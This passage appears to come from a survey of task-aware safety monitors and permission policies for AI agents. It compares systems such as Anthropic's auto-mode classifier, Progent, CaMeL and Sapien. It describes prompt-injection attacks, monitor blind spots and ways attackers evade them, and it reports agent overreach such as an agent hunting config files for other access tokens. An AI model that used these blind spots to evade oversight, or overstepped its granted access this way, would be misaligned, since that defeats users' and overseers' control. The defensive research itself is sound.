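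Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off every check, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each request carefully.

### What the classifier should read

When Anthropic took these measurements, the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed everything else the agent wrote, including the descriptions it attaches to its calls, and everything the tools returned. The classifier's input has since changed slightly. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, it now leaves out the agent's read-only lookups and includes CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Anthropic has also added some facts that the software checks itself, such as whether a code repository is public.

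Anthropic wants the classifier to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said," so it removes the agent's own text from the classifier's input. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier to allow an action it should block. For example, the agent might write that the user implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a file is certainly its own. Either claim could persuade the classifier even if it was an honest mistake.

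Meta made the opposite choice with AlignmentCheck, which reads the agent's reasoning. An agent may leave a bad intention out of its reasoning but still propose an action that breaks a rule, or it may reveal the intention in its reasoning while its actions look innocent. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

Tool outputs pose a different problem because they can contain planted instructions. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation", and the agent might obey. The classifier never reads the file, but it can still flag the action because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere. To succeed, an attacker would have to steer the agent into an action that the classifier, without seeing the planted text, would judge both safe and wanted by the user. The attacker would also have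 to get past a separate scanner that checks tool outputs for injections and warns the agent.

If the agent proposes to cancel a job with an ID number the user never mentioned, a classifier that doesn't see the outputs can't tell whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out the outputs protects better against injection.

Anthropic also tested two other sets of inputs. A version that received only the tool calls had the lowest miss rate of any version, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. A version that received everything, including the agent's text and the tool outputs, did worse on the cases of overreach than the version Anthropic chose.

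The version that read only tool calls had no access to the user's request, beyond what it might infer from earlier calls. It was in effect a model applying fixed rules, so the experiment comes close to a direct comparison of the two approaches within one product. Removing the task reduced misses and increased false blocks. This makes sense for the cases of overreach, because only the user's messages can justify allowing a dangerous action. Without them, the classifier has no reason to make an exception, whether or not the user wanted one.

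The post gives no figures for either alternative, so the size of the trade-off is unknown. The result also covers only overreach by an agent that is trying to help, so it doesn't show how the versions would compare against injections or dishonest users.

The version that read everything is harder to interpret, because Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool outputs at the same time. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame events. That is plausible, but either addition alone might have made the results worse.

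Yang and colleagues tested tool outputs separately, using a common procedure with several models. Adding the outputs left the overall miss rate about the same, at 62% against 58%. But when the request specified what the agent was allowed to change, adding them cut misses from 9% to 2%. This suggests that outputs can help a monitor identify what an action affects, but only when the request makes clear what the user permits. The outputs contained no planted instructions aimed at the monitor, so the test does not address Anthropic's main reason for removing them.

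Commercial products differ in whether their monitors read tool outputs. Yang and colleagues report that the monitor in Alibaba's Qwen Code, like Anthropic's, reads none, while the one in OpenAI's Codex reads shortened versions and can look up information itself.

### Related is not authorized

Anthropic's classifier also applies a different test from Task Shield's. Task Shield passes any action that contributes at all to the user's task. Anthropic instructs its classifier to check whether the user authorized the action, and states that being related to the user's goal is not enough. An action that would help complete the task is related to it, but is authorized only if what the user said covers it, including whatever makes it risky.

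In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent's credentials failed partway through a task, and it began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A working token would have let the agent finish the job, so the search was clearly related to the task. But the user hadn't offered those tokens, and someone might have issued them for a different purpose. Task Shield's scoring would probably pass the search as a reasonable intermediate step, whereas Anthropic's classifier is supposed to block it.

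In another case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name. Canceling a job matched the request, but the job the agent chose could have belonged to someone else.

A relevance test works reasonably well against prompt injection, because the attacker usually wants something the user's task doesn't involve. It is a poor defense against overreach, because an overeager agent is pursuing the user's task and almost everything it does is relevant. Task Shield's good results on AgentDojo are therefore little evidence of how it would handle an overeager agent.

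Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" does not authorize the agent to make the fix. Nobody spells out every step of a task, so a monitor that applied this standard to every action would block nearly all useful work. Anthropic avoids this by having the classifier first check the action against a list of dangerous categories. An action that matches none of them doesn't need the user's explicit consent.

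The classifier often fails at this last step. Anthropic examined its misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger, such as a force push or a deletion. It then found something in the conversation that looked like permission and didn't check whether that permission covered the action. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier accepted this as consent to a force push, which the user had never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as a general one.

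In these cases the user had given a narrow permission, and the classifier stretched it to cover a broader action. Nobody had forged a message or planted an instruction. A monitor that never reads the user's messages can't make this mistake, which probably explains much of the low miss rate of the version that read only tool calls. The same mistake may also explain why a second stage with room to reason lets more overreach through, since reasoning gives the model more opportunity to justify the action.

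Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but in March it reported that every fix did more harm than good. Users often give consent loosely, so a classifier that requires precise wording will block some actions that users meant to authorize.

Still, the current documentation sets a strict standard for approvals. The user must name whatever makes the action dangerous, such as the branch in a force push. An approval covers one action, and the classifier will block the next one unless the user made clear that the permission was ongoing. The classifier will block some actions even if the user approves them.

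Restrictions need much less precision. If a user says "don't push", the classifier should block every push, even one it would normally allow, until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, and the classifier has to find it again at every check. Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it drops the user's instruction, the restriction is lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

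## Deriving the permitted actions from the task

A deny rule keeps working however long the conversation gets, but few users will write new rules before every request. A language model can instead read the request before the agent starts and write a policy specifying which actions the task should need. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's calls against that policy. The policy depends on the task, as a classifier's verdict does, but the code enforces it like a fixed rule.

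Tiffany and colleagues give two reasons to trust the model that writes the policy more than the agent it constrains. The policy writer sees only the request and the tool descriptions, so text planted in an email or web page can't reach it. It also has a short, well-defined job, whereas the agent works through many steps and can drift from the task or improvise.

### What a policy can express

The simplest derived policy is a list of permitted tools. Conseca, the system that Tsai and Bagdasarian built, adds limits on arguments. For each tool, a model writes whether the agent may use it, what pattern the arguments must match, and why. The model reads the request and context that the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, this context included email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails.

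In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deleting mail and allows sending it only from Alice, to an address at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line. This is much narrower than general permission to send email, but it still matches the task only roughly. It would block a reply with the subject "Server down", and it would let a misled agent send a colleague any message with "urgent" in the subject line.

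Tsai and Bagdasarian ran Conseca on the 20 file and email tasks described earlier. The agent completed an average of 12.0, compared with 12.2 under the permissive fixed policy and none under the restrictive one. Unlike the permissive policy, Conseca blocked the planted request to forward sensitive messages. The exception was a task in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Some tasks failed because the policy denied steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file first. The security test used only one planted email.

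Conseca's policy stays the same throughout a task, although an agent often learns a recipient or a file name only partway through. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model revises the policy as tool results arrive. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name.

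The model that revises the policy reads tool results, so planted text can influence it. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, then P′ is a narrowing of P when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change that only narrows the permitted actions takes effect immediately. Any other change is an expansion and must be approved, either by a person or under a setting the developer has chosen. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates were expansions.

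With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though it was set to approve every expansion of the policy automatically. With updates switched off, the rate was 2.5%, so the initial policy, written from the request alone, provided most of the protection. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

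CaMeL, another research system from 2025, controls the flow of data. A model reads the request and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python. A separate model with no access to tools extracts values, such as an amount, from untrusted text. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks its origin before every tool call, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes. It could refuse a payment whose recipient came from a stranger's email. A rule that checks only the arguments can't do that, because an account number looks the same wherever the agent found it.

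### The refund as a policy

Sapien, the system Tiffany and colleagues built, can also control the order of calls and compare a call's arguments with the results of earlier ones. The refund example shows why this matters. A user asks the agent to refund the person who sent her money last week. As a list of tools, the tightest policy that lets the agent do this is:

```
list_transactions, send_money
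```

Tiffany and colleagues describe a stricter policy in words. In Sapien's notation, slightly simplified, it might look like this:

```
list_transactions@history
. send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(is_recent_sender),
             amount    = PREDICATE(is_recent_amount))

def is_recent_sender(recipient):
    return recipient in [t.sender for t in last_week(history.result)]

def is_recent_amount(amount):
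    return amount in [t.amount for t in last_week(history.result)]
```

The dot means "then". The agent must first list the transactions, and Sapien saves the result as `history`. The agent may then make one payment. The recipient must be someone who sent the user money last week, and the amount must match a payment she received that week.

Suppose Ana sent the user $60 last week and Raj sent her $400, and the user wants to refund Ana.

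| Payment the agent proposes | Tool list | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| $60 to Ana | Allow | Allow |
| $60 to a stranger | Allow | Block |
| $5,000 to Ana | Allow | Block |
| $60 to Ana a second time | Allow | Block |
| $400 to Ana | Allow | Allow |
| $60 to Raj | Allow | Allow |

Both kinds of policy solve the problem that the fixed rule could not. If the user had asked for an inbox summary, neither policy would include `send_money`, so the code would block every payment. But once the task calls for a payment, the tool list would let anyone steal any amount. The stricter policy limits the loss to one payment, and both the recipient and the amount must already appear in the history.

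The stricter policy tests the recipient and the amount separately, so it still permits the $400 payment, which is a theft if Ana is dishonest. Matching both to the same transaction would block the last two payments in the table but still allow $400 to Raj, because the request doesn't identify which sender the user meant. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If an inbox contains emails from two people called Bob and the user asks for a reply to Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either.

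Code also can't test whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. For such cases, a Sapien policy can have a language model answer a yes-or-no question about the two texts. Planted text might fool that model, but the model's answer can only further restrict what the rest of the policy allows.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

The to-do list that was a problem for Task Shield and Chrome's critic is also a problem for a policy written in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever tasks are listed on a web page, the policy writer can't determine which tools the agent will need until the agent has fetched the page.

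Sapien handles this by leaving a gap in the initial policy, which permits only fetching the page. A model then reads the list on the page and writes a policy for those tasks, which Sapien inserts into the gap. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user has chosen to let the page determine the tasks, and an attacker who could edit the page could just add a task.

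*Trident* (2026) compares several defenses on 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on content the agent reads. One defense, CaMeL, writes its whole program before the agent reads anything, so neither an attacker nor a legitimate email can add a step. With GPT-4.1, it let no attack succeed but completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs it blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the model that extracts data from the content failed.

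Progent completed many more of these tasks but was easier to attack. When the user approved every expansion, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that Progent's updates may loosen the policy if tool results contain planted instructions. The solver can prove that an update expands the policy, but someone still has to decide whether the expansion is justified. Even with an ideal reviewer who rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Presumably the policy was sometimes already broad enough to cover the attack, or the reviewer approved an expansion that didn't name the attacker's target.

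Trident's own design is a compromise in which the planning model receives information about untrusted text only as answers from a fixed set, such as yes or no, while other values stay sealed until a tool needs them. It completed 54% to 74% of attacked runs. It requested approval about once per run, and no attack succeeded when an ideal reviewer checked those requests. User requests like "do what this email says" were the hardest, because an attacker's instruction in the email looks just like the ones the user wanted the agent to follow. For these, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything.

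### Assuming the agent is hijacked

An attack can fail because the policy blocks it or because the agent ignores the planted text. Tiffany and colleagues removed the second possibility by assuming that the attacker controls the agent completely. They checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that a model would answer every yes-or-no question in the attacker's favor.

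By this test, Sapien's policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on which model wrote them. A tool list that a model derived from the same requests ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. Most of the protection therefore came from withholding tools the task didn't need. This fits the earlier observation that many of AgentDojo's attacker goals have little to do with the user's task.

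The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. The researchers wrote attacks that misuse the tools a task requires, such as changing a rejection to a strong recommendation in a summary of interview feedback. Sapien ruled out 62.5% to 85.0% of these attacks, while the tool list ruled out 22.5% to 35.0%. Each figure comes from only 40 attacks on 20 tasks. On the full set of 212 attacks, run with one model, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the tool list 32.4%.

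More than 80% of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text, often the content of a file or message the agent was supposed to write. A policy can require the agent to write to the right file, but a rule about tool-call arguments can't detect a dishonest recommendation in that file. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal, which was to make the agent output a particular sentence. This involves no tool call, so Sapien doesn't control it.

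The policies had little effect on how many ordinary tasks agents completed. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and about the same number of Toolathlon's. Tasks often failed because the policy writer guessed wrongly about data it couldn't see. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed "London Luxury". The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, mainly because writing the policy took time.

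These results depend on tools with narrow purposes. The researchers disabled Toolathlon's tool for running Python locally, which would have let the agent do almost anything, and required the policies to restrict shell commands. Sapien's results are therefore weak evidence about coding agents, which do much of their work through a shell.

### Comparing the agent with a plan or a second run

A related design predicts what an agent should do and treats departures as suspect. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) have an isolated model read the request and list the tool calls it expects. PlanGuard allows calls that exactly match one on the list and blocks calls to tools that aren't on it. If the tool is listed but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

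On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, PlanGuard reduced the success rate from 72.8% to zero. The researchers had told the agent to obey any command it found in tool results, so the agent's own caution doesn't explain the result. However, *Trident* points out that InjecAgent pairs user tasks with unrelated attacker goals, so the tool an attacker needs would rarely appear in the plan. The false-block results are more useful. Without the second model, PlanGuard blocked 27% of harmless calls in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often over trivial differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek". Adding the second model cut the overall false-block rate to 1.49%.

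If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the plan can establish that a payment is expected, but not who should receive it or how much it should be. The second model then decides whether to allow the payment. That model also reads the agent's reasoning, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives its prediction from the agent itself. Before each tool call runs, AttriGuard gives the agent the same task and history again, but with the tool results rewritten to weaken any instructions in them. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for sending one. If the agent no longer proposes the call, planted text probably caused it, so AttriGuard blocks the call. A model judges cases where the agent chooses the same tool but changes the arguments.

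None of the four standard attacks tested on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against AttriGuard, which reduced task completion by about 3% and roughly doubled token use. When attackers knew how the defense worked and could repeatedly refine their attempts against an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, they succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defenses tested. The AttriGuard paper excludes tasks in which the user hands the decision entirely to untrusted content, because planted instructions there may be indistinguishable from the content the user told the agent to follow.

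The second run tests for prompt injection and would probably catch little overreach. An agent that tends to delete more than the user asked for will probably propose the same deletion both times. PlanGuard and Sapien have a better chance of catching this because a separate model works out what the task needs before the agent encounters any obstacle.

### Permissions left open

Attack success rates and task completion reflect only the calls an agent proposed. In *AJAR*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured which other calls a defense would have allowed. They used AgentDojo's 97 tasks to construct 3,551 possible calls, most of which the tasks didn't need, and presented them to five defenses.

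In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct amount is 1,200, and the researchers also tried zero, 0.01 and 12,000. Progent allowed all four amounts, while CaMeL blocked them all, including the correct one.

Their main measure, over-privilege leakage, is the share of unneeded calls that a defense allows, weighted by potential harm:

leakage = Σ w(c) over unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls

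The weight w(c) is 1 for a harmless read and rises to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. In the table, Claude Sonnet 5 writes the policies or judges the calls. AC4A is another system that writes a policy for each task. Permission Assistant instead has a model judge each call from the request and the call alone.

| Defense | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed (points) |
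|---|---|---|---|
| List of the right tools | 0.355 | 100% | Not measured |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | Not measured | −3.4 |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 72% | −35.1 |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90% | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70% | −21.6 |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96% | −11.3 |
| List of the right tools and arguments | 0.002 | 91% | Not measured |

The two lists are reference points rather than real defenses, because the researchers wrote them using the benchmark's answers. The three systems that derive a policy left open less than a third as much as the perfect tool list, but more than 40 times as much as the list with the right arguments, so policies could be considerably tighter.

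Permission Assistant did about as well as the derived policies, and the differences among those four systems are within the margin of error. On this evidence, writing a policy first doesn't produce tighter permissions than asking a model about each call. The main advantages of writing the policy before the agent reads anything are that planted text can't influence it and that a person can inspect it before the agent starts.

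Auto mode's high score needs to be seen in light of its purpose. Anthropic designed it for software work, and it permits actions outside its dangerous categories whether or not the task needs them. The researchers also had to prompt Claude Code's agent to propose each call, and the agent didn't always comply. Auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of the calls that a task could legitimately include, while Permission Assistant refused 5.4% of the same calls, Progent 13.3% and CaMeL 32.3%.

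The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment of what a task needs. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of their labels. A call that achieves the user's goal counts as unneeded if the benchmark's solution doesn't include that tool, even if a reasonable user would accept the call.

Code enforces a derived policy consistently, but the model may write a different policy the next time it is given the same task. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests with identical inputs, each defense gave the same verdict on 91% to 98% of calls. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write policies for the same functions several times. The policies scored only about 0.76 for similarity, even at the setting that minimizes randomness. The researchers propose writing the policies during development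 instead, one for each function and likely purpose, so that developers can correct them. A model then only has to identify the user's purpose when the request arrives. This makes the policies more consistent, but developers must anticipate what users will want.

### Trusting the request

All these systems assume that the request is genuine and well meant. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien "does not vet or second-guess the task prompt." Shi and colleagues assume that the user's query is always benign, and Gong and Deng call the user's instruction the "absolute root of trust." *TraceGrant* (2026) lets outside data supply values for a task but derives all authority from a trusted user's request. In *ToolFence* (2026), the model that writes the policy receives an "authenticated" request. Authentication can link a request to an account but can't establish that its purpose is honest.

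The assumption is reasonable for prompt injection but fails for the thief in the stolen session. If he asked for a $60 "refund" to his own account, the model would write a policy permitting that payment, and the code would enforce it. A more precise policy would still permit the payment, because he requested it. Tiffany and colleagues leave harmful requests to the model's safety training and to content moderation, and suggest a separate confirmation step for risky actions. Progent and Trident also let an administrator add fixed rules that no request can override.

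## How the stated task changes false alarms and misses

A thief who requests a refund through a stolen session gets past any monitor that accepts the request as genuine. But most people who ask for a refund are honest, and a monitor that ignores their requests will block many legitimate refunds. Which monitor is better depends on how much a request reveals about an action and on how much harm false alarms and misses cause.

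### What a request reveals

Suppose a coding agent is about to force push. A monitor that sees only the command can go by nothing except how often force pushes are authorized. The user's request adds information to the extent that authorized and unauthorized pushes come with different requests. Bayes's theorem gives the exact relationship:

odds after reading the request = odds before × P(request | authorized) ÷ P(request | unauthorized)

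The odds are the number of authorized pushes for every unauthorized one. If a request is ten times as common before authorized pushes as before unauthorized ones, reading it multiplies the odds by ten. A request that is equally common before both leaves the odds unchanged.

The two probabilities usually differ widely for prompt injection. They differ much less for overreach, because a user might say "clean up my branches" before a deletion they wanted or before one they would have refused. A dishonest user chooses a request that fits the action, and if their requests are statistically identical to honest ones, no monitor can distinguish the two using only the text.

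### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 100 force pushes, 80 of which users asked for. A fixed ban blocks all 100, so it raises 80 false alarms and misses nothing. A task-relative check, which compares each push with the users' requests, raises 4 false alarms and misses 3 of the 20 unauthorized pushes when the requests are honest.

Now suppose an attacker can supply a convincing request for each unauthorized push with probability q. The check already missed three of these pushes, so only the other 17 can become new misses, and the expected number of misses becomes 3 + 17q. The check still makes four false blocks, because honest users write the same requests as before. The ban's results don't change, because they don't depend on the request.

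To compare the two, count every cost in false blocks and let one miss cost r of them. The ban costs 80, and the check costs 4 + r(3 + 17q). The check is therefore cheaper when

r < 76 ÷ (3 + 17q)

The 76 is the number of false blocks the check avoids, and 3 + 17q is the number of misses it adds.

| Monitor | False blocks | Misses | Cheaper than the ban if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
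| Fixed ban | 80 | 0 | |
| Task-relative check, q = 0 | 4 | 3 | 25 false blocks |
| Task-relative check, q = 0.5 | 4 | 11.5 | 6.6 false blocks |
| Task-relative check, q = 1 | 4 | 20 | 3.8 false blocks |
| No monitor | 0 | 20 | 4 false blocks |

The last column also gives the odds that a push the monitor allowed was authorized. With honest requests, the check allows 76 authorized pushes and three unauthorized ones, or about 25 to 1. If the monitor doesn't read requests, the odds are 4 to 1. When the attacker can always supply a convincing request, reading requests makes the odds slightly worse, at 3.8 to 1, because the check misses all 20 unauthorized pushes, as having no monitor would, and still blocks four authorized ones.

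Under this rule, the check is better than the ban for actions that do little harm. If a colleague has a copy of the overwritten branch, a bad push may do no more harm than two or three false blocks, so the check is better at any value of q. The ban is better for catastrophic actions even if every request is honest, because the check still lets through three bad pushes, and a push that destroys a team's only copy of its work could easily do more harm than 25 false blocks. The choice depends on how easily an attacker can supply the request only when a bad push does as much harm as about 4 to 25 false blocks.

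The example makes some important simplifications. It treats every miss as equally harmful, although a few bad pushes may do nearly all the damage. It also keeps the number of bad pushes at 20, but an attacker who finds the check easy to fool will probably try more often. And a false block does little harm if the developer can make the push by hand, but much more if the developer responds by switching the monitor off.

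### When harmful actions are rare

One in five of the invented pushes was unauthorized, a far higher share than most agents would propose. If only one in 100 were unauthorized and the check's error rates stayed the same, the ban would block 99 legitimate pushes for each bad one it stopped. With honest requests, a miss would then have to be 627 times as bad as a false block, up from 25, for the ban to do as well as the check. When q = 1, that threshold would rise from 3.8 to 94. The check is therefore the better choice when unauthorized pushes are rare, unless a miss would be extremely harmful.

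Rarity also lowers the share of a monitor's blocks that are correct. If π is the proportion of actions that are unauthorized, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, that share is

π(1 − m) ÷ [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

In the original example, 17 of the check's 21 blocks (81%) were correct. If only one push in 100 were unauthorized, about 15% of the check's blocks would be correct. The share of the ban's blocks that are correct would fall from 20% to 1%.

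Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false. Missing intrusions has much less effect on this share. At the lower false-alarm rate, a detector that catches only 70% of intrusions still has about 42% false alarms. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore the alarms, and cited studies of industrial plants suggesting that operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false.

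A monitor that reads the user's request has the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran the published prompt of Meta's AlignmentCheck on recorded AgentDojo sessions. The monitor received the request and the agent's actions but no tool outputs. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and 17.3% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be true. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, which would raise the share of true alerts to 32%, but on a second benchmark, AgentDrift, that share was below 8% with either model. These rates are for whole sessions. One wrongly flagged action is enough to flag a session, so the monitor has more chances to err in long sessions.

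Abbasi and colleagues also used AgentDrift to train several detectors that saw the agent's actions but not the user's request. On AgentDojo, none of them did better than chance. AlignmentCheck, which they hadn't trained on either benchmark, ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 93% of the time. Seeing the request may have helped, because a monitor can check whether actions serve a request even if it has never seen the tools involved. But AlignmentCheck also ran on far larger models than the trained detectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the request.

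The false-alarm rate matters most when harm is rare. *StepShield* (2026) compares a model that judges an agent's behavior with a guard that looks for fixed patterns. The model caught 95.4% of rogue behavior and the guard 86%, but the model wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless cases and the guard 78%. When 8.1% of cases were rogue, 60% of the model's alerts and 9% of the guard's were correct. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own agents, the monitor denied only about 1% of the actions it reviewed. If 1% of cases in *StepShield* were rogue, about 15% of its model's alerts would be correct.

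How much this matters depends on who deals with the false alarms. An agent can try again after a block, but if each block produces a question for the user, the false alarms add to approval fatigue.

### The same operation under different evidence

Most benchmarks pair harmful actions with harmless ones that look different, so a monitor can score well without considering permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes that shortcut with a benchmark called AuthorizationPairs. Each of its 50 scenarios places the same operation, with the same arguments, in four contexts. The evidence shows that the operation is permitted in two of them and forbidden in the other two. For example, a refund is permitted under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked it. Three annotators with security experience labeled the 200 contexts independently,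 and all three agreed on 186.

A rule based only on the operation gives the same verdict in all four contexts, so it is always wrong in two of them. Jing and colleagues tested eight monitors on 40 of the scenarios, with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests.

| Monitor | Forbidden requests allowed | Lawful requests blocked | No usable verdict (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
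| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 34 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the monitors made no mistakes, so a model can follow evidence of permission closely when the evidence is clear and genuine. That corresponds to q = 0 in the worked example. Qwen3Guard, which Jing and colleagues included as a control, allowed nearly everything because it checks text against a fixed list of unsafe content, and an unauthorized refund contains none. The monitors differ in their prompts and settings as well as their models, so the table can't show why one did better than another.

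Some apparent successes came from failed reviews. In a separate test, Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to list the policy's requirements and the supporting evidence along with its verdict. It allowed no forbidden requests, but it completed only 10 of the 80 lawful ones. In 125 of the 160 cases, the software couldn't use the model's answer, usually because of a formatting error, and treated it as a block. The model had actually denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden requests. When the researchers forced its output into the right format, it still allowed no forbidden requests and completed 71 of the lawful ones. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code counted refusals as blocks, which likewise made that monitor look safer than it was.

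Totals can also hide new mistakes. Compared with simply asking the model for a verdict, the corrected format allowed 13 more lawful requests but blocked two that had previously gone through. One of those two was a $75 refund under an active $100 delegation. In five of six repeat comparisons, the same change again led the model to allow some lawful requests it had blocked before and block others it had allowed.

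A second reviewer can reduce misses, but only by blocking more requests. Jing and colleagues measured this on 1,215 requests from public examples for Cedar and OpenFGA, another open-source permission system. The systems' own software determined which requests were lawful. On its own, Qwen3.5-27B allowed one of the 448 forbidden requests, letting a user view a folder because he owned a document inside it. It also blocked 10 of the 767 lawful requests. Requiring GPT-OSS Safeguard to approve each request as well prevented the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. One of the requests the two reviewers blocked came from a user who wanted to see an expense she had submitted herself.

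By the same reasoning as in the force-push example, the second reviewer is worth adding only if a miss does more harm than 171 false blocks. That threshold applies to the test, where 37% of requests were forbidden. Jing and colleagues give a formula for other proportions, which puts the threshold at about 9,900 if 1% of requests were forbidden. Both thresholds depend on a single wrong approval, so a different set of requests could change them greatly.

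The result also depends on the first reviewer. Qwen3.5-9B alone wrongly approved 261 requests. Adding Qwen3.5-27B removed 260 of those errors and blocked only eight more lawful requests.

### Telling an injection detector the task

The user's request can also help a monitor that checks the text an agent reads, before the agent proposes an action. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 prompt-injection detectors on tool outputs, along with two general-purpose models that were given the user's request. Liu asked the two models whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. With false alarms held to 1%, they caught 55% to 57% of the injections on AgentDojo and 54% to 78% on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The best dedicated detector caught 82% on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench without receiving the request.

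The dedicated detector was trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs, while the judges were small models following a single prompt. The comparison therefore shows that suitable training can matter more than access to the task, but not that access to the task is useless.

One small classifier, Sheltron, could run with or without the request. Including the request improved its overall ability to rank injected text above harmless text, but made it worse at the strict settings a deployed detector would need. At a 1% false-alarm rate on AgentDojo, its detection fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At its default setting, its false-alarm rate rose from 10.6% to 26.0% on harmless AgentDojo outputs and from 4.4% to 69.7% on τ-bench. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe running it with a request, and Liu suggests the model may never have learned to handle one.

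The judges also missed some kinds of attack. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code answers, one judge caught more than 60% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Attacks of the second kind stay close to the task, so comparing them with the request gives only weak evidence of an attack. But the judges also missed most injections that asked for an unrelated harmless task, even though these should be easy to catch that way. Liu used only one prompt, which was about actions and included an instruction not to flag ordinary requests between people. This may explain some of the misses. The attacks were all fixed in advance, and attackers who adapted to a detector would probably lower every detection rate.

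### How far context changes a verdict

People's judgments of what an AI system should refuse depend heavily on context. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 450 harmful-sounding questions with a safe and an unsafe context, which described such things as who was asking and why. About 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Context had a large and statistically significant effect on their judgments (p < 0.0001). A monitor that gives the same verdict in both contexts will therefore often disagree with people in one of them.

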